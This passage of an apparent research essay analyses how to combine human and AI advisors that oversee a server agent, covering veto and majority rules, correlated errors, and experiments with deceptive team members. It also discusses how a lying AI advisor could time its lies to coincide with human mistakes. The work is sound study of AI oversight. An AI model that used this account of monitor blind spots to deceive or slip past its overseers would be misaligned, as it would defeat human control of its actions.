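Whether the bookkeeper's separate vote makes the pool safer depends on how the votes are counted. So far the server agent has needed approval from all three advisors, so one objection stops a deletion. It could instead follow the majority, or go ahead as soon as any one advisor says yes. Replacing an AI advisor with the bookkeeper makes the pool much safer when approval must be unanimous, but less safe under the other two rules.

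### Veto, majority and permission

As before, a common cause corrupts every AI advisor on 5 percent of questions, each AI advisor fails separately on 5 percent of the rest, and the bookkeeper is independently corrupt on 20 percent. To keep the sums simple, we assume that a corrupt advisor always gives the wrong answer, approving bad deletions and objecting to good ones.

If every advisor has a veto, a bad deletion goes through only when all three are corrupt. The bookkeeper cuts the chance of that from 5.0 to 1.0 percent, as the earlier calculation found. But one corrupt advisor is now enough to block a good deletion. With three AI advisors, the chance that at least one is corrupt is

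$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.185$$

where the first 0.95 is the chance that the common cause doesn't strike. With the bookkeeper in one of the seats, it is

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.314$$

A majority vote goes wrong when at least two advisors are corrupt. For three AI advisors, the chance is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times (3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3) \approx 0.057$$

and for two AI advisors and the bookkeeper, it is

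$$0.05 + 0.95 \times (0.05^2 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.2) \approx 0.070$$

The common cause still makes the pool fail every time, because two corrupt AI advisors outvote the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper's vote matters only when the AI advisors disagree, and a third AI advisor would have settled those questions more reliably. Even a bookkeeper who never made a mistake would only lower the failure rate to 5.2 percent.

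Giving people most of the votes doesn't help much by itself. With one AI advisor and two independent bookkeepers who are each corrupt 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong on 7.1 percent of questions. If the bookkeepers are each corrupt only 10 percent of the time, this falls to 2.8 percent. So adding people can make a majority vote safer, but it requires more people, and less corruptible ones, than a veto does.

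Under the permission rule, one corrupt advisor is enough to let a bad deletion through, so the 18.5 and 31.4 percent rates of needless blocking under a veto become rates of harm.

| Rule | Bad deletion goes through: three AI advisors | Bad deletion goes through: mixed pool | Good deletion blocked: three AI advisors | Good deletion blocked: mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any advisor can veto | 5.0% | 1.0% | 18.5% | 31.4% |
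| Majority decides | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Any advisor can permit | 18.5% | 31.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Many software teams require permission from only one advisor when they let any one colleague approve a change to the code. Under this rule, if the first advisor refuses, an agent can ask the second and then the third.

Some evidence suggests that majority voting overrides useful dissenters in practice. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three AI judges checked claims against evidence that pointed both ways. The judges could answer that the evidence conflicted, but the panels sometimes picked a side anyway. In 14 of 27 such errors, all three judges picked the same side. In the other 13, one judge flagged the conflict and the other two outvoted it. Letting a single judge veto the verdict could have stopped those 13 errors, but preventing the first 14 would have required a different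 kind of judge. The numbers are small, but both problems were common.

### How bad a mistake has to be

Two economists worked out the general trade-off long before anyone had AI advisors. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, considered a committee of n members that accepts a project if at least k of them approve. Raising k lets fewer bad projects through but also rejects more good ones. The best k depends on how good the members are at spotting each kind of project, and on the ratio

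$$\beta = \frac{\text{share of bad projects} \times \text{loss from each}}{\text{share of good projects} \times \text{gain from each}}$$

A majority vote is best if β is 1 and members are equally likely to make either kind of mistake. By Sah and Stiglitz's formulas, a committee of three independent members who are each wrong one time in ten should require unanimity once β reaches 9, and only one approval if β is below one ninth.

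Bad deletions are rare, which lowers β, but some do extreme damage, which raises it. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 deletion requests are harmful. If each advisor has a veto, replacing one of three AI advisors with the bookkeeper stops about four more bad deletions and blocks about 1,270 more good ones, or about 320 needless blocks for each bad deletion prevented. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the folder might hold the only copy of last year's accounts, but not if there is a backup from last night.

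The calculation also assumes that advisors err equally in both directions, and real AI judges often don't. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined the kind of lenient judge that AICET described. In the study, 14 language models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. A majority vote caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could reject a piece of feedback, the panel caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. More than two thirds of the invalid feedback still got through, and the researchers needed human labels to find out that four was the right number.

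A veto is less attractive when the advisors are already strict. The seven AI judges in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) decided whether code was correct. On most questions they wrongly rejected 7.5 percent of the correct code, but where the vote was close enough for one judge to swing it, they rejected 33.7 percent. The panel had more strict judges than lenient ones. Letting any one judge veto code would have caused more of these wrongful rejections. A veto might still have been worthwhile, because the panel accepted 39 percent of the incorrect code when the vote wasn't close and 54 percent when it was.

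### Mentors who take turns

Mentors usually act one at a time, so the rule for combining them is less obvious. Ebtekar and Cohen give one of the most detailed accounts of an agent with several mentors, human or AI, which they call the Golden Handcuffs agent. Cohen and Hutter had proved that their pessimistic agent eventually does about as well as its one mentor, but not how quickly. Ebtekar and Cohen also give the rate at which their agent gets there.

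The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. At each step, it estimates the value of its best plan as an average of future rewards that gives earlier ones more weight. If the estimate is −1 or lower, it lets a mentor take that step.

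A small chance of disaster is enough to trigger this. Suppose L is 999 and the agent sees a 0.2 percent chance of receiving −999 forever. Even if it would otherwise get the highest possible reward at every step, the value of its plan is

$$0.998 \times 1 - 0.002 \times 999 = -1$$

and a mentor takes over.

If the agent asked for help only when it expected danger, it might never learn that a mentor knew a better way to do the job. So it also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. It picks a mentor according to odds fixed in advance and follows that mentor for a set period, and these periods slowly get longer over the run.

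Ebtekar and Cohen's first main theorem bounds the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor. That number grows hardly any faster than T^(2/3), where T is the length of the run. For a million steps, that is about 10,000, or 1 percent, ignoring constants that can be large. The share of time under a mentor's control also shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. One excellent mentor is enough for this result, as long as the odds of picking that mentor aren't negligible.

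The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event that a computer program could recognise from the record of the agent's actions and observations, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. There is a constant C such that, if

$$L \geq 2^{K + C}$$

the agent never causes the event "until one of the mentor policies does". The agent considers every computable world possible, including one in which the event brings −L forever after. The simpler the event, the more weight the agent gives to that world. Each additional bit needed to describe the event doubles the L that the designer has to choose.

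Under the two theorems, the agent's performance depends on the best mentor, but its safety depends on the worst, because the agent is only certain to avoid what all the mentors avoid. If the bookkeeper would never delete "tmp_archive" but an AI mentor would, nothing protects the folder when it is the AI mentor's turn. In effect, any one mentor can permit an action. Adding the bookkeeper to a group of AI mentors can make the agent more capable, but it doesn't give the bookkeeper a veto, and it adds another mentor who might make the disastrous move.

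Kosoy's theory already contained part of this asymmetry, since the advisor in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* can be mediocre as long as it is safe. With several mentors, a designer can rely on one for good ideas but needs all of them to be cautious.

A larger L provides some protection against a mentor's mistakes. If the designer makes L 100 times larger than the theorem requires for some event, then by Ebtekar and Cohen's formula, the agent can't cause that event until it has happened at least nine times. That would stop the agent from quickly picking up a mentor's habit of, say, restarting the server during business hours, but it wouldn't help if the first occurrence of an event wiped out the accounts.

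Even mentors who are each safe alone may be unsafe together. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee requires mentors who never cause the bad event, even when they take over after other policies have acted. Suppose an AI mentor always moves large files into a temporary folder before reorganising a disk, and always moves them back. The bookkeeper empties that folder every Friday, which has been harmless because the bookkeeper never keeps anything important there. If the agent switches from the AI mentor to the bookkeeper on a Friday afternoon while the accounts are in the folder, they will be deleted even though both mentors followed their usual routines.

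The performance theorem wouldn't measure this loss, because it compares the agent with what the best mentor could achieve from the present situation, however bad it is. Once the accounts are gone, no mentor can restore them, so the agent can easily do as well as the best mentor.

A designer could avoid some of these problems by treating the whole pool as one mentor that acts only when all its members agree. The theorems apply whether a mentor is one person or a committee. A single honest and competent member could then keep the mentor safe, but only if there is something safe to do when the members disagree. The server agent can usually wait, at least until the disk is full, but a car in the fast lane can't stop until its mentors agree.

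### Merged answers

Sometimes another model reads everyone's advice and writes a single answer, instead of the advisors voting. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what one dishonest member can do to such a team. They arranged seven language models in three layers. Three models answered a question, three more read those answers and wrote their own, and a final model combined the second set into one reply.

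On general questions, an AI judge compared the team's replies with those of an older GPT-4 model. The honest team won 49.2 percent of the comparisons, after an adjustment for length, while its final model alone won 38.1 percent. Wolf and colleagues then told one of the team's seven models, in the second layer, to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. The team's win rate fell to 37.9 percent, eliminating its advantage over the final model alone.

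The damage was even greater on a reading test in which each member saw only part of the text and the final model saw none of it. Although the honest members also knew the correct answers, one deceptive member cut accuracy from 92.8 to 44.3 percent, close to the 37.9 percent the final model got by guessing without the text. Leaving out the deceptive member's advice, and with it that member's part of the text, raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the final model and the style of deception. A deceptive member did much less harm when everyone in the first two layers had the whole text. In one such test, with a different final model, accuracy fell from 97.4 to 87.8 percent.

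A merged answer therefore offers the protection of neither a veto nor a majority vote, because an honest member can't stop a bad answer and one persuasive liar can sway the model that writes the final version. The experiment used only AI systems, so it doesn't show how well a person would have done as the final writer.

Wolf and colleagues found a fairly good defence, which was to sort the advice into two groups by meaning, throw out the smaller group, and pass the rest to the final model. This brought the win rate back to 50.2 percent and accuracy on the reading test to 82 percent. It works when one member lies and the others are honest. But in the server case, two AI advisors would write that the folder holds temporary files and the bookkeeper would write that it holds the accounts, so the filter would throw out the bookkeeper's correct answer.

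*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method for combining AI models, and this method can keep a veto. The algorithm takes a candidate answer from one of k models, chosen at random, and checks how likely each model was to produce that answer. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer. However "unsafe" is defined, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

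The designer chooses s. If s is 1, the guarantee needs only one safe model, because a model that would never have produced a candidate can block it. But a hostile model can then block all output by giving every candidate a likelihood of zero. With three models and s set to 2, a hostile model that did this would block only a quarter of the candidates that the other two rated equally likely, but the guarantee would need two safe models. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the decision.

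The bookkeeper can't be one of the advisors in Kalai and colleagues' algorithm, because people can't calculate the probability that they would have written a given paragraph. The algorithm could still supply one carefully checked AI opinion, which the bookkeeper could separately veto.

### What a veto costs

For a mixed pool of this size, a veto is the best of these rules when the action is irreversible and waiting is safe. For actions that are easy to undo, three AI advisors and a majority vote would usually be cheaper and, on these figures, more accurate. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee can save effort by consulting its members in sequence, so that later members see only what earlier ones have approved. But even if the bookkeeper goes last, they still have to read about 8,500 of the 10,000 requests, because most requests are harmless and the AI advisors approve them.

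The pool also needs a rule for advisors who don't answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, nearly 10 percent of the judgments were missing or unusable. Counting objections worked better than requiring ten approvals out of 14, partly because the approval rule counted a missing answer as a rejection. But that test measured average accuracy. For an irreversible action, the agent should probably treat silence as a refusal, because otherwise it could delete the accounts while the bookkeeper is on holiday.

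Breast cancer screening shows how a veto can work in a real mixed pair, and how easily its benefits can disappear. In the UK, two people read each scan, and disagreements go to a further review called arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI on past scans from 45,602 women. When a flag from either reader counted, the person and the AI together caught 65.4 percent of cancers, compared with 55.7 percent for two people. These figures include cancers that doctors found up to 39 months after the scan. The mixed pair also raised more false alarms, correctly clearing 88.2 percent of healthy women, compared with 91.3 percent for two people.

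The mixed pair sent 53 percent more cases to arbitration, where pairs of human readers made the final decision. The arbitrators removed most of the false alarms but also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. They had some reason to overrule it, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check. Arbitration shrank the mixed pair's lead in catching cancers from nearly ten percentage points to just over one. The arrangement still halved the number of initial human readings without making results worse. But letarbitrators dismiss objections, and most of the extra safety gained by allowing either reader to object was lost.

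Leaving every objection in place has its own problems. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested voting among parties who shared an AI model and had to agree on changes to it. A two-thirds majority passed a change that harmed the third party, while unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct repair. Vetoes also leaked information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another voted, and estimated the other's secret limit as 37; the actual limit was 38. An agent that sees every objection could learn in the same way which deletions the bookkeeper never questions.

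The paper's best remedy was to let a veto stand only if an independent tester remeasured the disputed cases and confirmed the objection. This settled the conflicts, but it was bound to work because the experiment gave the tester the true answers. Checking is still often feasible in practice. If the bookkeeper objects to deleting "tmp_archive", somebody can check what is in the folder over a separate connection, which is much better than asking a manager whether the bookkeeper is being too cautious.

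Safety engineers call a needless block a spurious trip when a protective system shuts down a plant that was running safely. Ye (2020) explains in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that an international standard for the process industries requires designers to specify how often this may happen, but engineers often concentrate on dangerous failures and know little about spurious ones. The designer of the server agent could set a similar limit before giving the bookkeeper a veto. The mixed pool blocks nearly one good deletion in three, which would probably exceed that limit, and staff who lose that much time to false alarms will soon look for a way to switch the veto off.

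## Whether people and AI systems make the same mistakes

The case for giving the bookkeeper a veto assumed that the bookkeeper's mistakes were independent of the AI advisors' mistakes. Researchers have tested people and AI models on the same questions and counted how often both got the same ones wrong. People generally share fewer mistakes with the models than the models share with one another, but still far more than chance would produce. A real bookkeeper would therefore probably help less than the imaginary one.

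### Measuring shared mistakes

Frequent agreement between two advisors doesn't show that they make the same mistakes, because accurate advisors agree whenever both are right. If two advisors are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both are wrong on 1 percent, so their results match on 82 percent even though they share no weakness. Two independent advisors who are each right half the time match on only 50 percent.

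Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two advisors are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share that independent errors would produce. Then

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two advisors are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions. If each is 90 percent accurate, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. If each is 50 percent accurate, k is 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. The less accurate pair has a higher k because chance explains less of its agreement.

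Goel and colleagues' own measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for the probability a model gives each option. Distinguishing between wrong answers makes no difference when the server agent asks whether to delete a folder, because there is only one wrong answer. It matters when the agent asks which of five folders to delete, because two mistaken AI advisors can outvote the bookkeeper only if they pick the same wrong folder.

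Most other studies use the ordinary correlation between two advisors' errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the advisors are wrong on exactly the same questions. If the advisors are wrong on shares q₁ and q₂ of the questions, both are wrong on

$$q_1 q_2 + \rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

In a pool of two advisors, the one-honest condition fails when both are wrong. If each is wrong on 10 percent of questions, both are wrong on 1 percent when their errors are independent, and on 4.6 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

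The correlation also gives a rough idea of how many advisors a large panel is really worth. Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of judgments has correlation ρ, the variance shrinks only as much as it would with

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judgments. For ten AI judges with a correlation of 0.21, that is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 4.8. By this formula, a panel of nine AI judges worth only two independent ones, like the one described earlier, would have an average correlation of about 0.44.

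This effective number is a good guide to averages, a fair guide to majority votes, and a poor guide to vetoes. A veto fails only when every advisor is wrong at once, so its designer needs to know how often that happens.

### AI models fail together

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Their measure adjusts for accuracy, so this isn't just good models agreeing on right answers.

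A pool of AI advisors can become safer as its members improve, even if their errors become more correlated, but the benefit of asking a second model declines. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are wrong on 8.8 percent of questions. If their successors are each wrong on 5 percent, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 3.1 percent. But when one of the newer models is wrong, the other is also wrong 62 percent of the time, up from 44 percent for the older pair.

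AI models also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent correct, against 41 percent for the small Qwen model). Every judge favoured models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, probably because a judge misses mistakes it would have made itself. So the designer of the server agent should look for advisors that differ from the agent as well as from each other.

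Those models are now old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent ones, including the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 544 puzzles meant to be easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The puzzles come in sets of four close variants, and the models tended to fail on the same variant. In sets where at least three models failed, the variant with the most failures accounted for 61 percent of them on average, compared with the 43 percent expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together had 11 failures.

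The correlations were higher still when models had to spot fake photographs. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had an AI model describe each one and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 fakes. Four models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba then judged every picture. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. All four models missed the same 38.8 percent of the fakes. Tan and colleagues calculate that if the models had been independent, all four would have missed only 9.9 percent.

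That comparison assumes that every fake is equally hard to spot, but some generators make much more convincing fakes than others. If the four models had erred independently on each generator's pictures, at the rates that Tan and colleagues report, about 29 percent of the fakes would still have fooled all four. So about two thirds of the excess arises because a generator that fools one model usually fools the rest. An insurer is still at risk from these shared errors, because a fraudster can choose the generator.

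The models also never called a real photograph fake, so all their mistakes were fakes they judged to be real. This bias may be partly correctable. When Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with the model's stated confidence and ranked the pictures by how fake they seemed, three of the four models separated real from fake better than people did. A designer could therefore set a lower threshold for calling a picture fake, which would catch more fakes but cause some false alarms. It might also make the models' errors less alike, though the study doesn't test this.

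### How much people add on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues also compared the mistakes people and models make when working alone, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets. In some datasets, raters had to decide whether a household robot should carry out a request, whether an AI system was lying, or whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious. Others tested cultural knowledge, factual research, reasoning and fairness, or whether raters could tell which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

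The researchers recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgments, a third of them from people working without AI help. Three unaided people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The AI answer was the most common of five from the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

On the 3,163 questions set aside for testing, the errors of people and models correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of the two models. The accuracies that Shi and colleagues report can be used to calculate how often each pair was wrong together.

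| Pair | Error correlation | Both wrong, if errors were independent | Both wrong, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and Gemini | 0.60 | 11.6% | 25.1% |
| Sonnet and people | 0.41 | 11.7% | 20.9% |
| Gemini and people | 0.41 | 12.4% | 21.9% |

Pairing Sonnet with people rather than with Gemini cut joint failures by about a sixth, a small gain compared with the fivefold improvement in the bookkeeper example. People and Sonnet were still wrong together nearly twice as often as independent advisors would have been.

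Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 percent of the 3,957 questions. People answered a little over a third of those correctly, which is 12.7 percent of all the questions. They were wrong on 63 percent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with only 24 percent of those it got right.

In the earlier formula for a bookkeeper who shares some of the AI advisors' failures, this would make s 63 percent. A pool of two AI advisors and the bookkeeper would then approve

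$$0.05 \times 0.63 + 0.0005 \approx 0.032$$

or about 3.2 percent of bad deletions. Independence gave 1.0 percent, and three AI advisors gave 5.0. This is only a rough transplant, since the questions weren't about deleting folders. It may also flatter the bookkeeper, because questions that fool several models at once are probably harder for people than questions that fool Sonnet alone.

People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were less accurate overall than either model.

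Whether a correction helps depends on the rule for combining human and AI decisions. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Letting people veto requests that Sonnet accepted would have stopped all 48, while blocking only 15 safe requests.

The pattern was different when people and Sonnet judged whether a trading agent had lied to its manager about using inside information. Sonnet wrongly accused the agent of lying in 31 cases that people correctly judged honest. It also caught every lie that people caught, plus four they missed. People improved accuracy by correcting false accusations, but a veto can't use those corrections because it lets people add objections, not remove them.

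The 12.7 percent probably overstates the share of AI answers that people would correct in general. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they screened more than forty candidates and kept only those on which a model scored below 70 percent. They rejected a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code because the model got 95.8 percent right, which left at most 4.2 percent of its answers for people to correct. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which would presumably make fewer mistakes.

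Errors in the answer keys probably push the correlations the other way, and could make every pair of advisors, including the pair of models, look more alike than it is. The researchers accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90 percent accurate. If a label is wrong and two advisors both give the right answer, the study counts them as making the same mistake. Shi and colleagues give a debatable example, in which the answer marked correct is for a robot to refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

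### Low correlation and plain guessing

Tan and colleagues also showed their photographs to 136 volunteers, who judged 20 each. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. The two groups looked for different things. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomato. All four models called it real with high confidence, and one cited its natural textures. A volunteer rejected it because nobody would serve food like that. With receipts, volunteers called 51.3 percent of the real ones fake, often because of creases and crooked text. The best model judged 90 percent of all receipts correctly.

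But a low correlation can also come from guessing. Someone who decides by tossing a coin makes errors unrelated to anyone else's, and is no use as an advisor. The volunteers came close to guessing on fakes from the hardest generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They spotted 48.5 percent of those fakes but also called 35.8 percent of genuine photographs fake, so they were only about 1.4 times as likely to object to one of these fakes as to a genuine photograph. If volunteers could veto insurance claims, they would stop about half of the fraudulent claims that used these fakes and more than a third of the honest claims.

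To assess a human advisor, a designer therefore needs to know how much more often the person objects to bad actions than to good ones on the questions that fool the AI advisors. The bookkeeper who recognises the accounts does well on this measure. Correlation alone is not enough, because a bookkeeper who objected to a random third of the folders would have a low correlation with the AI advisors but would object to good and bad actions equally often.

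*Humanity's First Exam* gives better evidence that people and models have different strengths, and don't just make different random errors. Before finishing their test, Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 candidate puzzles without tools. People did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, at 76 percent, and best on vision, at 84 percent. The 18 models later did best on the mathematical puzzles in the final test, at 98 percent, and worst on vision, at 83 percent. Across 19 narrower kinds of puzzle, the correlation between the human and model accuracy rankings was −0.64. People struggled with logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which the models often failed to do.

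The test's design favours this conclusion, because the researchers wrote every puzzle to make at least one model fail. Only the order of the accuracy scores is therefore comparable, not their levels. The correlation also compares kinds of puzzle rather than individual mistakes. There is weaker evidence from individual puzzles. The models scored 89 percent on those that all four people had solved and 93 percent on those that three of the four had solved, so the puzzles people found harder were no harder for the models. However, the researchers had already dropped puzzles that fewer than three people solved, which left little variation in difficulty.

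This difference may also be temporary. Mistakes of visual perception made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, but the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, already gets 97.8 percent of the puzzles right on a single try. In a year, designers may need a reason other than better visual perception to include people in the pool.

People and models did make one kind of mistake in common. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. The models did something similar in 8 percent of their wrong answers, either accepting a false premise or solving the well-known version of a riddle whose details had changed. The folder called "tmp_archive" can lead to the same kind of mistake, because its name suggests a familiar answer that a bookkeeper in a hurry may accept as readily as an AI advisor does.

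### Errors in forecasting

The premise of a mixed pool looks weaker in forecasting. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI forecast without knowing exactly how good it is. If the person knew exactly how their own forecast and the AI's related to the truth, nearly any new information in the AI's forecast would help. Without that knowledge, they need a guarantee that holds in every case they consider plausible.

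In their main model, each forecast is a noisy measurement of the truth. Byun and Wilder prove that the person can always gain by giving the AI forecast a little weight if it has at least some minimum connection with the truth and the two sets of errors are not positively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

$$\gamma < \delta\, u$$

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI forecast and the truth, and u is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's forecasts, once calibrated, leave unexplained. If those forecasts explain 80 percent of the variation, u is 0.2, and γ has to be less than a fifth of δ. The more accurate the person's forecasts are, the smaller γ has to be relative to δ.

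The same condition applies with the roles reversed, when a designer has tested an AI advisor thoroughly but doesn't know how good the bookkeeper is. The more accurate the AI is, the more the bookkeeper's errors have to differ from the AI's before the designer can be sure that listening to the bookkeeper helps.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation on two sets of real forecasts, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both now old models. It was 0.22 for 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of an effect, and 0.96 for ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events.

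The second figure deserves little weight as evidence against mixed pools, because unpredictable events produce shared errors among all sensible forecasters. If two people forecast a series of coin tosses and both always say 50 percent, they make exactly the same error on every toss. Their errors have a correlation of 1, yet they share no false belief.

The data also look odd. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent would give 0.25 at most. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell from 0.451 to 0.216. That instruction should not make forecasts more accurate. Either the human and AI forecasts were both badly wrong in the same direction on many questions, or something went wrong in matching forecasts to outcomes.

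The correlation of 0.22 is more believable and close to what Tan and colleagues found for photographs, but it is still positive. Byun and Wilder tried prompting the models to predict and correct human errors, to reason differently from people or from their own first attempt, and to ignore background information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation.

That exception was the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, which moved the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The prompt raised the error of the model's own forecasts by about a quarter, but combining them with the human forecasts reduced the human error by 6.5 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for the model's ordinary forecasts. The gain is small and comes from one of 12 attempts, so it justifies trying to train models for this purpose but not relying on the prompt.

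### Mistakes that somebody wants

Nearly all of these results concern honest errors on test questions. Some of Shi and colleagues' questions were about deceptive AI systems, but the advisors were not trying to deceive anyone. Even for honest errors, a correlation measured on one set of questions may not hold on another. Byun and Wilder found that the relationship between human and AI forecasts varied considerably by topic.

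The fake photographs come closest to a deliberate attack. Convincing fakes work on people, unlike the adversarial perturbations described earlier. Tan and colleagues write that developers have tuned the best image generators to remove the flaws that people notice, and the resulting images fool the models too. The six generators ranked in almost the same order for people and for models by how hard their fakes were to spot, with only two adjacent generators swapping places. The two groups' errors on individual pictures overlapped weakly, but both groups did worst against the same generator.

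An attacker can more than double the chance of fooling both a person and an AI system by choosing the right image generator. Suppose that Gemini 3 Flash and a volunteer both check a photograph and either can reject it. Suppose also, generously, that their errors are independent on pictures from the same generator. A fake from a randomly chosen generator then gets past both about 20 percent of the time, while a fake from Gemini 3 Pro Image gets past both about 44 percent of the time. The volunteer still helps, because if Gemini 3 Pro took the volunteer's place, about 80 percent of the fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image would get past both checks.

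A serious forger could do better than that. Tan and colleagues took one picture from each generator for each description, without selecting the most convincing. A forger could make a hundred pictures and submit the best. The researchers also told the volunteers that some pictures might be fake, and a claims clerk who isn't expecting fakes would probably catch fewer.

An AI advisor that lies only on a few important questions is even harder to assess, because it could choose questions that people also get wrong. People were wrong on 35.4 percent of the questions in Shi and colleagues' test, so it would have many to choose from. If it predicts human mistakes well, nearly all its lies will coincide with them, but its measured correlation with people could still be close to 0.41.

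## What people can still judge on tasks beyond their ability

A lying AI advisor would most easily deceive people about work they don't understand at all. Suppose the server agent wants to replace the company's backup program with 40,000 lines of its own code. The bookkeeper is honest and badly wants the accounts to survive, but can't read code. The one-honest condition requires an advisor who is both honest and competent, so the bookkeeper doesn't meet it on this question. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the same worry on a larger scale, with models producing "millions of lines of incredibly complicated code" that nobody can follow.

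A bookkeeper who guessed would be no more useful than a coin toss, because they would object to good and bad requests equally often. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, a coin toss would stop 50 harmful ones and block 4,950 good ones.

A person's vote is useful only if they do better than chance on questions they couldn't have answered alone, or if someone can turn those questions into ones they can answer.

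### Ordinary people against a small model

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests and put them to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini. Three to five people answered each question. The model answered each one 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They dropped one set of factual questions from the main comparison because the model got 98.3 percent of them right, and they used part of the rest for calibration. On the remaining 952 test questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time and the model's answer was right 68.9 percent of the time.

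| Type of question | Number | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Long reading passages (QuALITY) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Facts that need a web search (FACTS Search) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Lying (Web of Lies) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
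| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| AI systems with a hidden aim (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |

People trailed the model by 24 points on graduate-level science and by 32 on the puzzles. On Hidden Agenda, they narrowly beat it, by 50 questions to 49. Across all three deception tests, people got 66 percent right and the model 73 percent, a much smaller gap than on the other tests.

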